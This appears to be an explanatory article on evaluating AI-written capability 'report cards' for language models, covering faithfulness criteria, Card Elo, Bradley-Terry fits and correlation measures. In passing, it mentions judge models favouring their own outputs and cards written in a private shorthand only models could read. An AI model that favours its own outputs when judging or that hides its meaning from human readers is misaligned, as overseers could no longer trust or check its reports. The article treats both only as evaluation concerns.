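# Checking whether model-written descriptions of an AI model's abilities match its measured performance

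## Model-written capability descriptions and what makes one faithful

A capability description is a text in which one language model (a program that generates text, like the one behind ChatGPT) describes how well another language model performs on a skill or topic and where it fails. A typical description takes a subject such as high-school physics and assesses the model on each sub-topic. These descriptions are easy to produce, since someone only has to collect a model's answers and ask a second model to assess them. Checking the assessment takes much more work, because readers can't tell from a confident paragraph about a model's weakness in optics whether the model is actually weak in optics.

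### Why anyone wants such texts

Reports usually summarize a model's ability as one accuracy score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with agreed answers. Two models can have nearly the same score but fail on quite different kinds of questions. *TIDE* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorted questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark that spans many academic disciplines, into narrow skills and compared OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 scored 85.2% overall and Opus scored 86.2%. On anatomical structure, GPT-5.4 scored 61.9% and Opus 81.0%, but on contract law GPT-5.4 led by 88.9% to 77.8%. Successive versions of the same model can also differ in this way. On DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, the overall scores of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 differed by only 0.7 points, but accuracy on computations with large numbers fell by 41.2 points from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4.

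The true gaps are probably somewhat smaller than these, because Chen and colleagues report the largest differences out of many, and picking the largest favours skills where chance pushed the two models apart. The gaps are also less reliable if few questions test each skill. Scores of 61.9% and 81.0% could come from 13 and 17 right answers out of 21, a difference of only four answers. But they could also come from 65 and 85 out of 105, and the method does require at least 100 questions in a group when it builds its tree of skills.

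Other work supports the general pattern. *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-Offs of Foundation Models* (2024) grouped 46,000 questions from 12 benchmarks by the skills they require. Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three leading models of that year, were within 0.4% of each other in overall accuracy. Yet Gemini was on average 18% more accurate than the other two at computing molar mass and 19% less accurate at applying constitutional law. When the researchers sent each new question to the model strongest on the relevant skills, accuracy rose by 3%, so at least part of the skill differences carried over to questions not used to measure them. In *QualEval*, Murahari, Deshpande and colleagues objected to single metrics on practical grounds, because they give a developer nothing to act on and someone still has to sift through the dataset by hand.

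Reading every log by hand is impractical for large datasets, according to *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the UK AI Security Institute, the evaluation group METR and several other bodies. One example in the guide covers 400 attempts at computer-security challenges, each allowed up to 2.5 million tokens (words or pieces of words). A keyword search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few of the cases in which a model had refused to continue, but it missed refusals that were worded differently. The guide therefore uses language models for part of the reading and has people validate the results.

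A capability description is supposed to be more detailed than a single score and shorter than the full set of answers, so that people can read it and act on it. But it can turn out no better than the score. *MADE* (2026), which presents a system for generating evaluation reports, gives an example based on a set of Korean-language exam questions. Going from Qwen3-14B to the much larger Qwen3-235B raised overall accuracy by 13.32 percentage points but lowered it in algebra and information technology. One rival system's report only paraphrased the 13.32-point figure it had been given. A second rival analysed the data but still concluded that the larger model "improves broadly". MADE's developers chose this example, and it concerns only one query, so it doesn't show how common such reports are.

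### The roles, and why some questions stay hidden

Producing and checking a capability description involves three roles. The tested model answers questions, and the writer model reads those answers and writes the description. The judge model then chooses between two descriptions or two outputs, or grades a text. *Report Cards* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) calls the tested model the "student" and the writer model the "evaluator". One model can fill two of these roles, though a judge model from the same family as the writer model may well share its blind spots.

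The checker also needs to test the description on held-out questions, which the writer model never sees. The description is a claim about a skill, and the skill extends beyond the sampled questions. A description can summarize 40 sampled answers perfectly and still be wrong about the answer to another question.

### How PRESS writes a report card

Yang and colleagues introduced the report card, a capability description that lists about ten sub-topics with an assessment of each. Their procedure for writing one, PRESS, starts from 40 questions on a single topic and the tested model's answers.

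The writer model reads the tested model's answers to the 40 questions in five rounds of eight. In each round, it writes a partial summary of the strengths and weaknesses those eight answers show, then combines it with the card from the earlier rounds. It can do this by concatenation, which places the new assessments after the old ones, or by merging, which turns the two texts into one. The result can have at most 768 words and 12 criteria, where a criterion is one sub-topic with its assessment. The fifth round produces the final card.

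The writer model works in rounds because it may overlook subtle behaviour if it gets everything in one pass, as Yang and colleagues explain on their project page. Eight answers are few enough to read closely. But merging the partial summaries can misrepresent how often a slip occurs. If a slip occurs once in the first batch and once in the fourth, both summaries may omit it as a one-off, or both may include it and make it look like a habit once merged. Which of these happens depends on how the writer model worded its summaries, and the word limit makes some loss unavoidable.

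One report card in the paper covers Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta, on physics. Each point in a card names an area and assesses the tested model's strengths or weaknesses in it. An invented example is "Unit conversion: usually picks the right formula, but is often off by a factor of 1,000 when a question mixes grams and kilograms."

The writer model's instructions affect how much readers can trust its descriptions. It sees the reference answer to each question that has one, so on a physics test it doesn't have to work out whether the tested model got the number right. Open-ended tasks may have no reference answer. The writer model then has to decide what counts as a good answer, and its mistakes about the subject lead to mistaken claims about the tested model.

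Yang and colleagues also instruct the writer model to prefer "judgmental phrasing", which makes the text testable. "Struggles with unit conversion" is much easier to refute than "discusses unit conversion in several answers". But the instruction also pushes the writer model towards verdicts when it has little evidence, as will often be the case with 40 questions.

If ten sub-topics share 40 questions, each gets about four. Even if a tested model is equally good at all ten and answers 80% of questions correctly in each, it has about an 18% chance of getting at least two of the four wrong in a given sub-topic, and about an 86% chance of doing so in at least one of the ten. So a writer model that calls a sub-topic weak whenever at least half the answers are wrong would usually find a weakness in a model that has no particular weakness. Real cards may be more reliable than this, because a writer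 model can also look at how an answer goes wrong, and the same unusual mistake in two answers out of four may be informative. Still, the calculation suggests treating the verdict on any single sub-topic as a hypothesis until someone tests it on more questions.

### Four things "faithful" can mean

Faithfulness, broadly, is how accurately a description reflects the tested model's measured behaviour. "Measured behaviour" could mean any of four things, each of which sets a different requirement: the answers that the writer model read, the tested model's overall score, its results on new questions about one claim, or the individual answers that somebody is trying to predict.

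The least demanding kind of faithfulness is source support, which means that the answers the writer model read support what it wrote. The line about grams and kilograms has source support if several of the 40 answers contain that mistake. Researchers who study hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up, often use "faithful" in roughly this sense. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites one definition of unfaithful output as "the divergence of generated content from user input", and says that many researchers confuse this with other meanings of the word. Evaluators can check source support using the existing answers, without asking new questions.

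A description can also be right about the model's overall level, so that a reader who has only the text can correctly judge how good the model is or, given several descriptions, rank the models correctly. Yang and colleagues use "faithfulness" in this sense. They want the behaviours in a card, "taken as a whole", to capture the model's overall capability, and they test this with Card Elo, a rating they compute from a judge model's choices between cards.

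Claim accuracy is stricter because each separate statement has to hold on held-out questions. If the card includes the line about grams and kilograms, new questions that mix the two units should produce that error more often than comparable questions that do not. Chen and colleagues ran a related check on lists of weak skills. They identified the weak skills on one half of the questions and compared their order of severity with the order on the other half, using a rank correlation (1 for an identical order, around 0 for no relation). For Claude Opus 4.6 on MMLU-Pro, the correlation was 0.94 with their own method, 0.80 with EvalTree, another method that builds a tree of skills, and 0.20 with QualEval. Chen and colleagues developed the method that scored highest, so the comparison is not independent, but the QualEval result still suggests that a ranking of weaknesses may be drawn from real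 data and largely fail to carry over to new questions.

Predictive gain is how much better a reader can predict the tested model's answer to a particular question with the description than without it. Researchers already measure this for models' explanations of their own answers. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a separate predictor model reads such an explanation and tries to predict the first model's answer to a related but altered question. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses a two-phase experiment to test whether people and model judges predict better once they have the explanation. The same design works with a capability description in place of the explanation.

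A card can easily meet one of these requirements and fail another. The evenly competent model from the calculation above gave two bad answers on optics, so a remark about optics on its card can have full source support but no claim accuracy. Another card might mix up which of optics and circuits a model is strong in and which it is weak in. If the two mistakes cancel, readers still form the right idea of the model's overall level. A card that lists only the failures of an excellent model is true in every line, but anyone who compares it with a more generous card for a mediocre model will rank the two models in the wrong order.

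Unlike the other criteria, predictive gain can come from a false claim. Suppose the tested model gets 70% of unit conversions wrong but is described on its card as always getting them wrong. The claim is exaggerated, but a predictor who had expected right answers will still do much better with the card than without it. A true claim can also leave predictions unchanged, if the predictor would have assumed the same thing about any model.

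The four are also matters of degree. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which discusses explanations of single predictions, objects to treating faithfulness as a binary property and then showing that a given method lacks it. It argues for graded criteria that measure how faithful an interpretation is in practice and how likely it is to be faithful. That advice suits report cards. If nine of a card's 12 criteria hold up on new questions, the card is useful, provided that its readers know about the other three.

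### Specificity, clarity and inner reasoning

Specificity is how well a description distinguishes one model from another, whether or not its statements about ability are right. Yang and colleagues measure it by contrastive accuracy, the rate at which a reader correctly matches two models' answers to their two cards. Accurate detail can raise this score, but a high score is not a reliable sign of faithfulness, and faithful cards can score low. If two models have the same strengths and weaknesses, faithful cards for them will be nearly identical and have almost no specificity.

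Clarity depends on the text and its human readers. Yang and colleagues call it interpretability, and had volunteers who knew the subject matter score cards from 1 to 5 for clarity, relevance and informativeness. The scores were consistently above 4, but they didn't measure accuracy, and a reader can find a wrong assessment clear and informative. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) makes a similar point about explanations, which can be fluent, coherent and persuasive without capturing what produced the model's output. This surface appeal is usually called plausibility.

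Much of the literature on faithfulness is about a different question, whether an explanation matches a model's internal reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg define a faithful interpretation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind a prediction. Nobody can observe that process directly, so researchers use indirect tests that rest on differing assumptions, and the thesis describes validating faithfulness as an open problem. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) argues that the existing tests look only at a model's outputs, and so measure whether those outputs are consistent with each other rather than whether an explanation is faithful.

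This objection mostly doesn't apply to capability descriptions, because they can be checked against the model's outputs. For example, its answers can show whether it loses a factor of 1,000 when a question mixes grams and kilograms. The exception is language about the model's internal workings, which judgmental phrasing probably encourages. "Confuses mass with weight" can be read as a prediction about which wrong answers the model will give, which is testable, or as an account of what happens in the network when it produces them, which no number of answers can confirm. All four requirements apply only to the first reading.

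### Three invented cards

Three made-up cards for the same tested model, again on physics, illustrate the definitions. The vague card consists of one true sentence: "The model makes some errors." The style card describes only the model's phrasing, not its ability. It states that the model opens with "Certainly!", sets every formula on its own line and closes with a one-sentence summary. This description is accurate and fits no other model in the comparison. The encoded card is a detailed, accurate report card converted into Base64, a standard encoding that turns text into an unreadable string of letters, digits and symbols.

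| | Vague card | Style card | Encoded card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source support | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Right overall level or order | No | No, with a complication | Yes, for a reader able to decode it |
| Claim accuracy | Yes, trivially | Yes, but only about style | Yes |
| Predictive gain on right and wrong answers | Close to none | None from its content | Yes, for a reader able to decode it |
| Specificity | None | High | Probably high |
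| Clarity to people | Readable, uninformative | Good | None |

The vague card's one claim holds for a model that scores 95% and for a model that scores 60%, so no set of held-out questions is likely to refute it. A checker who counts only the share of true claims would give this card 100%, and would give a more specific card with nine correct claims and one wrong only 90%. Any test of claim accuracy must therefore also give credit for what a claim rules out. Predictive gain does this more or less automatically, since a predictor who learns that the model makes some errors still doesn't know where to expect them.

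The style card is close to a case that Yang and colleagues consider, in which a card identifies a model by its "GPT-isms", the verbal habits typical of OpenAI's models. The style card faithfully describes how the model writes but not what it can do, so contrastive accuracy cannot substitute for faithfulness. The complication in the table arises when the reader recognises the model. A judge model that connects "Certainly!" with a particular product may also have learned that the product is good at physics, and may then rank the card correctly from memory, even though the card contains nothing about physics.

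The paper also gives the example of a card written in Base64, which is a mild case because anyone with a computer can decode it. A private shorthand that only language models could follow would be worse. Yang and colleagues raise this possibility because the readers in their tests of specificity and faithfulness are themselves language models, which might find such a card both specific and faithful. The card would meet the definitions above, but it would be useless to people who wanted something shorter than the full set of answers. Its predictive gain would be large with a model as predictor and zero with a person, so any figure for predictive gain has to be reported along with who or what made the predictions.

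## Comparing the ranking the descriptions imply with the ranking from outputs

The most direct way to test a set of report cards is to have a reader rank the tested models from the cards alone (the implied ranking), then compare that order with one based on the models' actual answers (the reference ranking). This checks whether the cards convey the models' overall level, not whether individual claims are accurate. Yang and colleagues ran this test on 17 models in 2024.

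### Turning card comparisons into ratings

A judge model reads the cards of two tested models on one topic, such as high-school physics, and has to choose which model is better at it without seeing either model's answers. Judge models may favour whichever text comes first, so the judge compares each pair twice, once in each order. Seventeen models form 136 pairs, so each topic takes 272 judgments, and each model appears in 32 of them.

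To get Card Elo, Yang and colleagues convert the verdicts into Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. Every model starts at 1200. After each comparison its rating changes by an amount that depends on how surprising the result was:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. K limits how far one comparison can move a rating, and Yang and colleagues set it to 32. The expected result depends on the gap between the two models:

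expected result = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

Two models rated 1200 each have an expected result of 0.5. The winner gains 32 × 0.5 = 16 points and the loser drops 16, so their ratings become 1216 and 1184. The winner's expected result is now about 0.546, so a second win adds 32 × 0.454, or about 14.5 points, and the ratings become roughly 1230.5 and 1169.5. The gains keep shrinking as the gap widens. At a gap of 400 points, the stronger model should win ten times out of eleven under the formula, and one more win adds only about 3 points.

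The same arithmetic shows that when the judge model reads each pair in both orders, a pure position bias produces a near tie. Suppose the judge ignores the content and always picks the first card. Each model then wins once. The model that lost the first comparison gains about 17.5 points from the second, because it beats a higher-rated opponent, and the two finish at about 1201.5 and 1198.5.

The tie is only approximate, because Elo slightly favours whichever model won last. That is presumably why Yang and colleagues shuffle the comparisons before computing the ratings. Shuffling prevents a systematic advantage, but a single random order can still favour one model by chance. Averaging the ratings over many shuffles would remove most of this effect. *Ranking Unraveled*, by Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, lists inconsistent rankings among the problems with applying Elo to language models.

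### Turning outputs into a reference ranking

MMLU, a large benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, has an answer key, so nobody needs to judge the outputs. Yang and colleagues compare each pair of models question by question. A model wins if it answers correctly and the other does not. If both are right or both are wrong, they count the question as a tie and drop it. With 60 questions and 272 pairings (each pair in both orders), this makes 16,320 comparisons per topic. That is 120 comparisons of outputs for each pair, against two comparisons of cards. The 60 questions seem to be separate from the 40 that the writer model read, since the test batch elsewhere in the paper is the same size.

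The figure of 16,320 comparisons makes the reference ranking look more precise than it is. It counts each comparison twice, once with each model first, but the order doesn't change which answers are correct, so only 8,160 comparisons are distinct. The total also includes ties, which never affect a rating.

The MMLU reference ranking is close to a ranking by accuracy. If one model gets 48 of the 60 questions right and another gets 42, the first wins six more questions than it loses, however their mistakes overlap. The same holds for every pair, because questions that both models get right cancel out. Ranking the models by their total wins minus losses against all opponents therefore gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy. Elo can depart from that order somewhat, because it also depends on which model beat which, and when.

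The size of the rating gaps depends on how much the models' correct answers overlap, though. Suppose both models are right on 38 questions, the first alone on ten, the second alone on four, and neither on eight. The first wins ten of the 14 decided questions, which corresponds to an Elo gap of about 159 points. If each of the 46 ties counted as half a win, as a draw does in chess, the gap would be about 35 points. If the second model's 42 correct answers all fell among the first model's 48, the first would win all six decided questions, and the gap would keep growing as long as the pattern continued. So dropping ties widens some gaps much more than others, even when the difference in accuracy is the same.

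Yang and colleagues also tested Chinese grammar correction, an open-ended task in which the model corrects mistakes in a sentence, for example by restoring the missing last syllable of the idiom *lao sheng chang tan* ("cliché"). The 100 entries come from a private dataset of about 10,000, so the tested models are less likely to have seen them in training. For each pair of models, a judge model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, reads both corrections of 16 randomly chosen entries and picks the better one, again in both orders.

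The researchers left out the Llama 3 models, which kept replying in English. The total of 3,360 comparisons is consistent with 15 remaining models, which form 105 pairs, and 32 comparisons per pair. The grammar ranking is a weaker reference than the MMLU ranking because any mistake GPT-4o-mini makes as a judge directly affects it. GPT-4o-mini is also one of the ranked models, and judge models sometimes prefer their own output.

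### Measuring the agreement

Yang and colleagues use R² to measure how well Card Elo agrees with the output ratings. R² can mean the squared correlation, which measures how closely the ratings follow some straight line. It can also mean a stricter score that treats the card ratings as direct predictions of the output ratings and penalizes any difference between them.

Four invented models show the difference.

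| Model | Output rating | Card rating | Output minus card |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1350 | 1400 | −50 |
| B | 1250 | 1150 | 100 |
| C | 1150 | 1250 | −100 |
| D | 1050 | 1000 | 50 |

The cards correctly rank A first and D last but swap B and C. Both sets of ratings average 1200. Multiplying each model's two differences from 1200 and adding up the products gives 55,000. The squared differences add up to 50,000 for the outputs and 85,000 for the cards, so the squared correlation is 55,000² / (50,000 × 85,000), or about 0.71.

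The squared errors in the last column add up to 25,000, and the output ratings' squared distances from their average add up to 50,000, so the stricter score is 1 − 25,000/50,000 = 0.50. The squared correlation is higher because it allows for a change of scale. The best straight line through these points shrinks each card rating's distance from 1200 by about a third, so the cards' exaggeration of those distances doesn't lower the squared correlation.

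Squared correlation seems the fairer choice because Card Elo and the output ratings need not share a scale. A model's Card Elo comes from 32 comparisons, while its output rating on an MMLU topic can come from many hundreds, and dropping ties widens some gaps between output ratings. Yang and colleagues probably used squared correlation, because they describe the MMLU result as an average correlation across topics. But they don't give the formula, and the example shows that the choice of formula can change the figure a lot.

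Squaring the correlation removes its sign, which is a worse flaw than leniency. If every card rating in the example moved to the same distance on the other side of 1200, A would get 1000, B 1250, C 1150 and D 1400. The worst model would then have the highest card rating and the best model the lowest. The correlation would change from 0.84 to −0.84, but its square would still be 0.71.

A rank correlation reveals the reversal. Spearman's version gives both sets of ratings ranks from 1 to n, where n is the number of models, and takes the difference d between the two ranks of each model:

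ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

In the original example, B and C are each off by one rank, so the squared rank differences sum to 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. In the reversed example, A and D are each off by three ranks, so the sum is 18 and ρ = −0.8. The table also includes a set of cards with the correct order but every gap doubled.

| Card ratings for A, B, C and D | Squared correlation | Score as direct predictions | Spearman's ρ |
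|---|---|---|---|
| 1400, 1150, 1250, 1000 (original) | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.8 |
| 1000, 1250, 1150, 1400 (reversed) | 0.71 | −3.90 | −0.8 |
| 1500, 1300, 1100, 900 (gaps doubled) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.0 |

The direct-prediction score is negative in the second row because the cards predict the outputs much worse than using the average for every model would. In the third row, the score is 0 even though the cards rank the models perfectly, so the score is a poor measure of ranking.

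A judge model seems very unlikely to reverse a whole ranking, since it would have to prefer cards that say "struggles with" to cards that say "excels at". A reversal on a single topic is more plausible, particularly if the models have similar scores on that topic, and an average could hide it. Correlations of 0.9 on one topic and −0.9 on another average to zero, but their squares average to 0.81. Anyone who repeats the test should report the signed correlation for each topic.

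Rank correlation also helps when one weak model dominates the result. Suppose the output ratings of four models are 1300, 1290, 1280 and 930, and their card ratings are 1280, 1290, 1300 and 930. The cards reverse the order of the top three, but the squared correlation is still 0.99 because almost all the variation comes from the weak model, which the cards correctly place far below the others. Spearman's ρ is 0.2.

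Even a rank correlation can come mostly from agreement about the weak models. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) compared how nine methods of measuring persuasiveness ranked a set of language models. Across the eight methods that the researchers considered reliable, the average Spearman correlation between two methods was 0.25. It was 0.35 among the ten models that the researchers ran locally and 0.00 among the five that they reached through companies' interfaces. Most methods ranked the smallest models near the bottom, but the rankings of the larger models varied.

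The models in the Card Elo test also vary widely in ability, from small ones such as Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B to GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. Yang and colleagues chose MMLU and Chinese grammar because the models differ considerably on them. That is a sensible start, since a ranking can't be checked if all the models are equally good. But high agreement may come mainly from telling small models from large ones. A separate correlation for the best six or seven models would show whether the cards can also rank close competitors, which is usually what someone choosing a model needs.

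Some disagreement is inevitable even if the cards are perfect, because chance affects both rankings. A model that answers 70% of a topic correctly in the long run will typically score about six percentage points above or below that on a set of 60 questions. If each ranking would correlate at 0.8 with a fresh repeat of itself, two rankings of exactly the same ability would also correlate at about 0.8, for a squared correlation of 0.64. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* corrected for this noise and its average rose only from 0.25 to 0.29, so it concludes that noise alone is unlikely to explain the disagreement. The same correction would work for cards, but it requires a second set of cards from 40 new questions and a second reference ranking from 60 new ones.

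The number of models also limits precision. With 17 models, two unrelated sets of ratings have a low average squared correlation, about 0.06. With four models the average is about 0.33, which is why the invented examples can only illustrate the formulas. But even with 17 models, a measured squared correlation of 0.80 is consistent with true values from about 0.53 to 0.93, by the usual approximation. Adding topics narrows this range less than one might expect, because every topic uses the same 17 models.

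### How Card Elo compared with the alternatives

Card Elo agreed with the output ratings better than either alternative that Yang and colleagues tried. It had the highest R² on Chinese grammar and on MMLU, where they averaged over topics and found largely similar results across them.

One baseline used each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. A model's rating is the same for every topic, so this baseline can match a reference ranking only as far as ability in a topic such as physics or grammar follows general popularity. Card Elo did better, which suggests that the judge model learned more from the cards than roughly which models people like. But Arena ratings are not a demanding baseline for exam questions, since voters may also reward tone and layout. Each model's accuracy on the other MMLU topics would have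 been harder to beat.

It is also unclear which model was tested as "Claude 3.5 Sonnet". The paper's tables give its identifier as claude-3-sonnet-20240229, which belongs to the older and weaker Claude 3 Sonnet. If this is only a typing error in the tables, it changes nothing. If the researchers did test the older model, the comparison of cards with outputs is still fair, provided that both came from that model. But the Arena baseline would be less reliable if they used the rating of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model's identity also determines whether any model wrote its own report card, because the writer model was the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

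The other alternative replaced each card with a few of the model's actual answers, which the judge model compared in the same way. The results depend heavily on which answers are chosen, because a small sample from a good model may happen to include two mistakes. Yang and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure ten times with different samples. They reported both the average R² of the single runs and the R² after averaging each model's ratings over all ten. Averaging the ratings reduces the effect of chance, and it improved the agreement. Card Elo still had a higher R² than both versions, although the averaged one used ten times as many comparisons.

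This result supports report cards as a compact way to pass on evidence. It is weaker evidence that prose is better than raw answers, because the two didn't contain the same evidence. The writer model had read 40 answers, with the reference answers where these existed, while the judge read only a few in a single run. A fairer comparison would give the judge all 40 answers, marked right or wrong.

Yang and colleagues also cite the small number of comparisons as an advantage of cards. On MMLU this saves little work, because checking two multiple-choice answers against a key takes almost no computation once the models have answered. Comparing two cards of up to 768 words takes a call to a judge model, and the cards have to be written first. The saving is substantial for grammar correction, where the 15 models need 210 card judgments instead of 3,360 output judgments. Even with five rounds of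 writing for each card, the total is far lower.

The same measure can compare different ways of writing a card. On four MMLU topics (high-school mathematics, physics and chemistry, and machine learning), Yang and colleagues tested PRESS, their five-round procedure, against a one-pass method in which the writer model reads all 40 answers at once. PRESS had the higher R² on most of the topics, and its fifth-round card beat its first-round card on all four. The improvement between rounds is unsurprising, since the first card was based on eight answers and the last on 40. The comparison with the one-pass method is more informative because both cards were based on 40 answers, and it suggests that reading in small batches helps. The evidence for this is thin, because only four topics were tested and PRESS did not have the higher R² on all of them.

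### Whether the result holds for newer models

Yang and colleagues presented the work at a NeurIPS workshop in 2024, and newer systems have since replaced every model in it, including the writer and the judge. No one appears to have published a repeat of the Card Elo test on later models. Newer writer models may well produce better cards, but the tested models have also become harder to tell apart, and their remaining mistakes may be harder to describe.

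Reusing easy exam questions in a repeat would make the reference ranking unreliable. If two models each answer 95% of questions correctly and their mistakes are unrelated, they differ on only about six of 60 questions, and their ranking depends on those six. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a study by researchers from LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions, cites a finding that nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks show signs of this problem.

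That study also comes closest to a modern version of the test, although its judge models read transcripts, the full records of how a model solved a task, rather than summaries by a writer model. The researchers used past benchmark results in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. For each half-year, they used the previous half-year's models as references and selected the questions that the three best reference models had all answered correctly. The judge model then compared newer models with the references by reading only correct solutions to these easy questions. The researchers used its choices to predict each new model's ability on the remaining, harder questions.

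For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the predictions had a mean squared error of 0.26. A baseline that gave each new model the average ability of the references had an error more than five times as large. When the judge model scored transcripts one at a time, the error was 1.01, and the improvement over the baseline was not statistically significant. This is decent evidence, from much more capable models, for the pairwise format that Card Elo relies on. Squared error is also stricter than squared correlation, since a reversed ranking would have produced very large errors.

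*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* found that the raw solutions contained a strong signal of ability even though all of them were correct, and that predictions tended to improve as the judge model read solutions to more questions. The few-answers baseline may therefore have done badly in 2024 mainly because it used so few answers, or because the judge model of that time extracted less information from them.

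The method was less reliable when the researchers applied it to earlier periods. In mathematics and science, pairwise judging did no better than the baseline in four of ten combinations of subject and half-year. Judges calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models, which appeared in early 2025 and write out their working at length before they answer. A judge model that reads cards might avoid this mistake because it never sees the working. The writer model does see it and could underrate an unfamiliar kind of answer in the same way, most likely on open-ended tasks.

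## What agreement between the two rankings does and does not show

Yang and colleagues treat close agreement between Card Elo and the output ratings as a sign that report cards are faithful. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The reference ranking measures the skill.
2. The two rankings are independent, so they don't agree merely because they share a source of error.
3. High agreement means that the descriptions are good.
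4. If the ranking is right, the statements in the descriptions are right too.

Yang and colleagues define faithfulness in terms of a model's overall capability, so they don't strictly need the last premise. But anyone who reads a card to learn where a model fails relies on it.

### Whether the reference ranking measures the skill

A short test often puts two similar models in the wrong order. Suppose one model answers 80% of physics questions correctly in the long run, another answers 75%, and their mistakes are unrelated. The better model has about a 74% chance of coming out ahead on 60 questions (counting a tie as half a win) and about a 98% chance on 600. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for models that work on tables of data, derives a general rule for two independent benchmarks of equal size. As both benchmarks grow, the disagreement between their rankings shrinks exponentially, at a rate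 set by the pair that is hardest to tell apart. Most of the remaining errors therefore involve models of nearly equal ability. Some pairs have no meaningful order. For example, *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) describes pairs of recent models that each got at least 171 of 180 questions right and differed by one answer.

That is a minor problem for Card Elo, since swapping two nearly equal models barely changes a correlation across 17 models. Elo's dependence on the order of the matches is a more serious problem. In chess it makes sense to give recent games more weight, because players improve and decline. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of multilingual evaluation, points out that language models have fixed weights, so the order of their matches carries no information. Yet Elo favours whichever model won last, by about three points in the earlier example where each model won once.

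The order of wins and losses can make a large difference to the Elo gap over a longer run. If one model wins 10 of 14 decided questions against another, the final gap is about 42 points when the wins come first and about 175 points when the losses come first.

Those extreme orders are very unlikely here because Yang and colleagues shuffle the matches. The order matters more when the models are closely matched. In *Elo Uncovered*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) simulated 1,000 matches between two models and replayed the same results in different orders. The ratings were stable when one model won at least 60% of the matches. When the win rate was close to 50%, the two ratings often crossed back and forth within a single order, and a larger K made this worse. Averaging over 100 or more orders made the ratings stable.

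A Bradley-Terry fit avoids the problem altogether. It gives each model one fixed score, θ, and assumes that

probability that model i beats model j = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

The fit then finds the scores that make the whole set of results most probable. That probability is a product with one factor for each comparison, so the order of the results doesn't affect the scores. For the pair with ten wins and four losses, the fitted difference is ln(10/4), or about 0.92, which corresponds to 159 points on Elo's scale. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) reports Bradley-Terry scores alongside Elo because they don't depend on order. If a model wins every comparison, its best-fitting score is infinite. This could easily happen with cards, since the best model on a topic has only 32 comparisons to win. A small penalty on extreme scores keeps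 the score finite.

If every pair is compared equally often, the Bradley-Terry order is the same as the order by number of wins. The card comparisons have two judgments for every pair, so anyone with the raw verdicts can check the Card Elo order by counting wins.

The MMLU comparisons don't meet this condition, because Yang and colleagues drop ties and some pairs tie far more often than others. In the earlier example of two models with 48 and 42 correct answers out of 60, 46 questions were ties. Chatbot Arena counts a tie as both a win and a loss. If Yang and colleagues did the same, every pair would again have equal weight, and the Bradley-Terry order on MMLU would match the order by accuracy exactly. Dropping the ties may not change the order much, though. *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (2025) added artificial ties to comparisons of five models,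 and the rankings still correlated at 0.8 when half the outcomes were ties. But five models is a small test, and the share of ties in the earlier example, 46 of 60, is well over half.

Using Bradley-Terry doesn't make rankings with close scores any harder to overturn. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the few votes whose removal would most change a leaderboard (*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*). On Chatbot Arena, removing two of 57,477 votes was enough to replace the top model. In those two votes, a version of GPT-4 had unexpectedly lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. On MT-bench, which has 80 carefully designed questions and expert annotators, replacing the top model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes. The rankings were generally easier to overturn when the scores were close.

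These are worst cases because the researchers chose which votes to remove. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) also tried random changes and measured their effect on the whole ranking with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. As many as 30 random changes hardly affected the ranking. This is reassuring for a test that compares whole rankings rather than first place. It is less reassuring for cards than for large leaderboards, because 30 verdicts would be 11% of the 272 card judgments on an MMLU topic.

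Elo and Bradley-Terry also both assume that preferences are transitive. If a judge model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, no ranking can represent its verdicts. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) measured how often such cycles occur when a judge model compares answers to the same instruction. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, they appeared on about 4% of instructions when each of three models was clearly better than the next, and on 8.5% when all three were similar. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was 21–23% in every case. But averaging GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all instructions and both orders of presentation left no cycles among 20 models.

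Cycles between models can't occur on MMLU, because one model wins more decided questions than another exactly when it has more correct answers. They can occur in the grammar task, where each pair has only 16 entries, and in the card comparisons, where each pair has only two verdicts. Seventeen models form 680 groups of three, and a judge that picked each pair's winner at random would produce cycles in about 170 of them. A count far below 170 would suggest that the judge ranks the models consistently. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) describes a more complete version of this check, which splits a set of comparisons into a part that fits a single ranking and parts that are cyclic.

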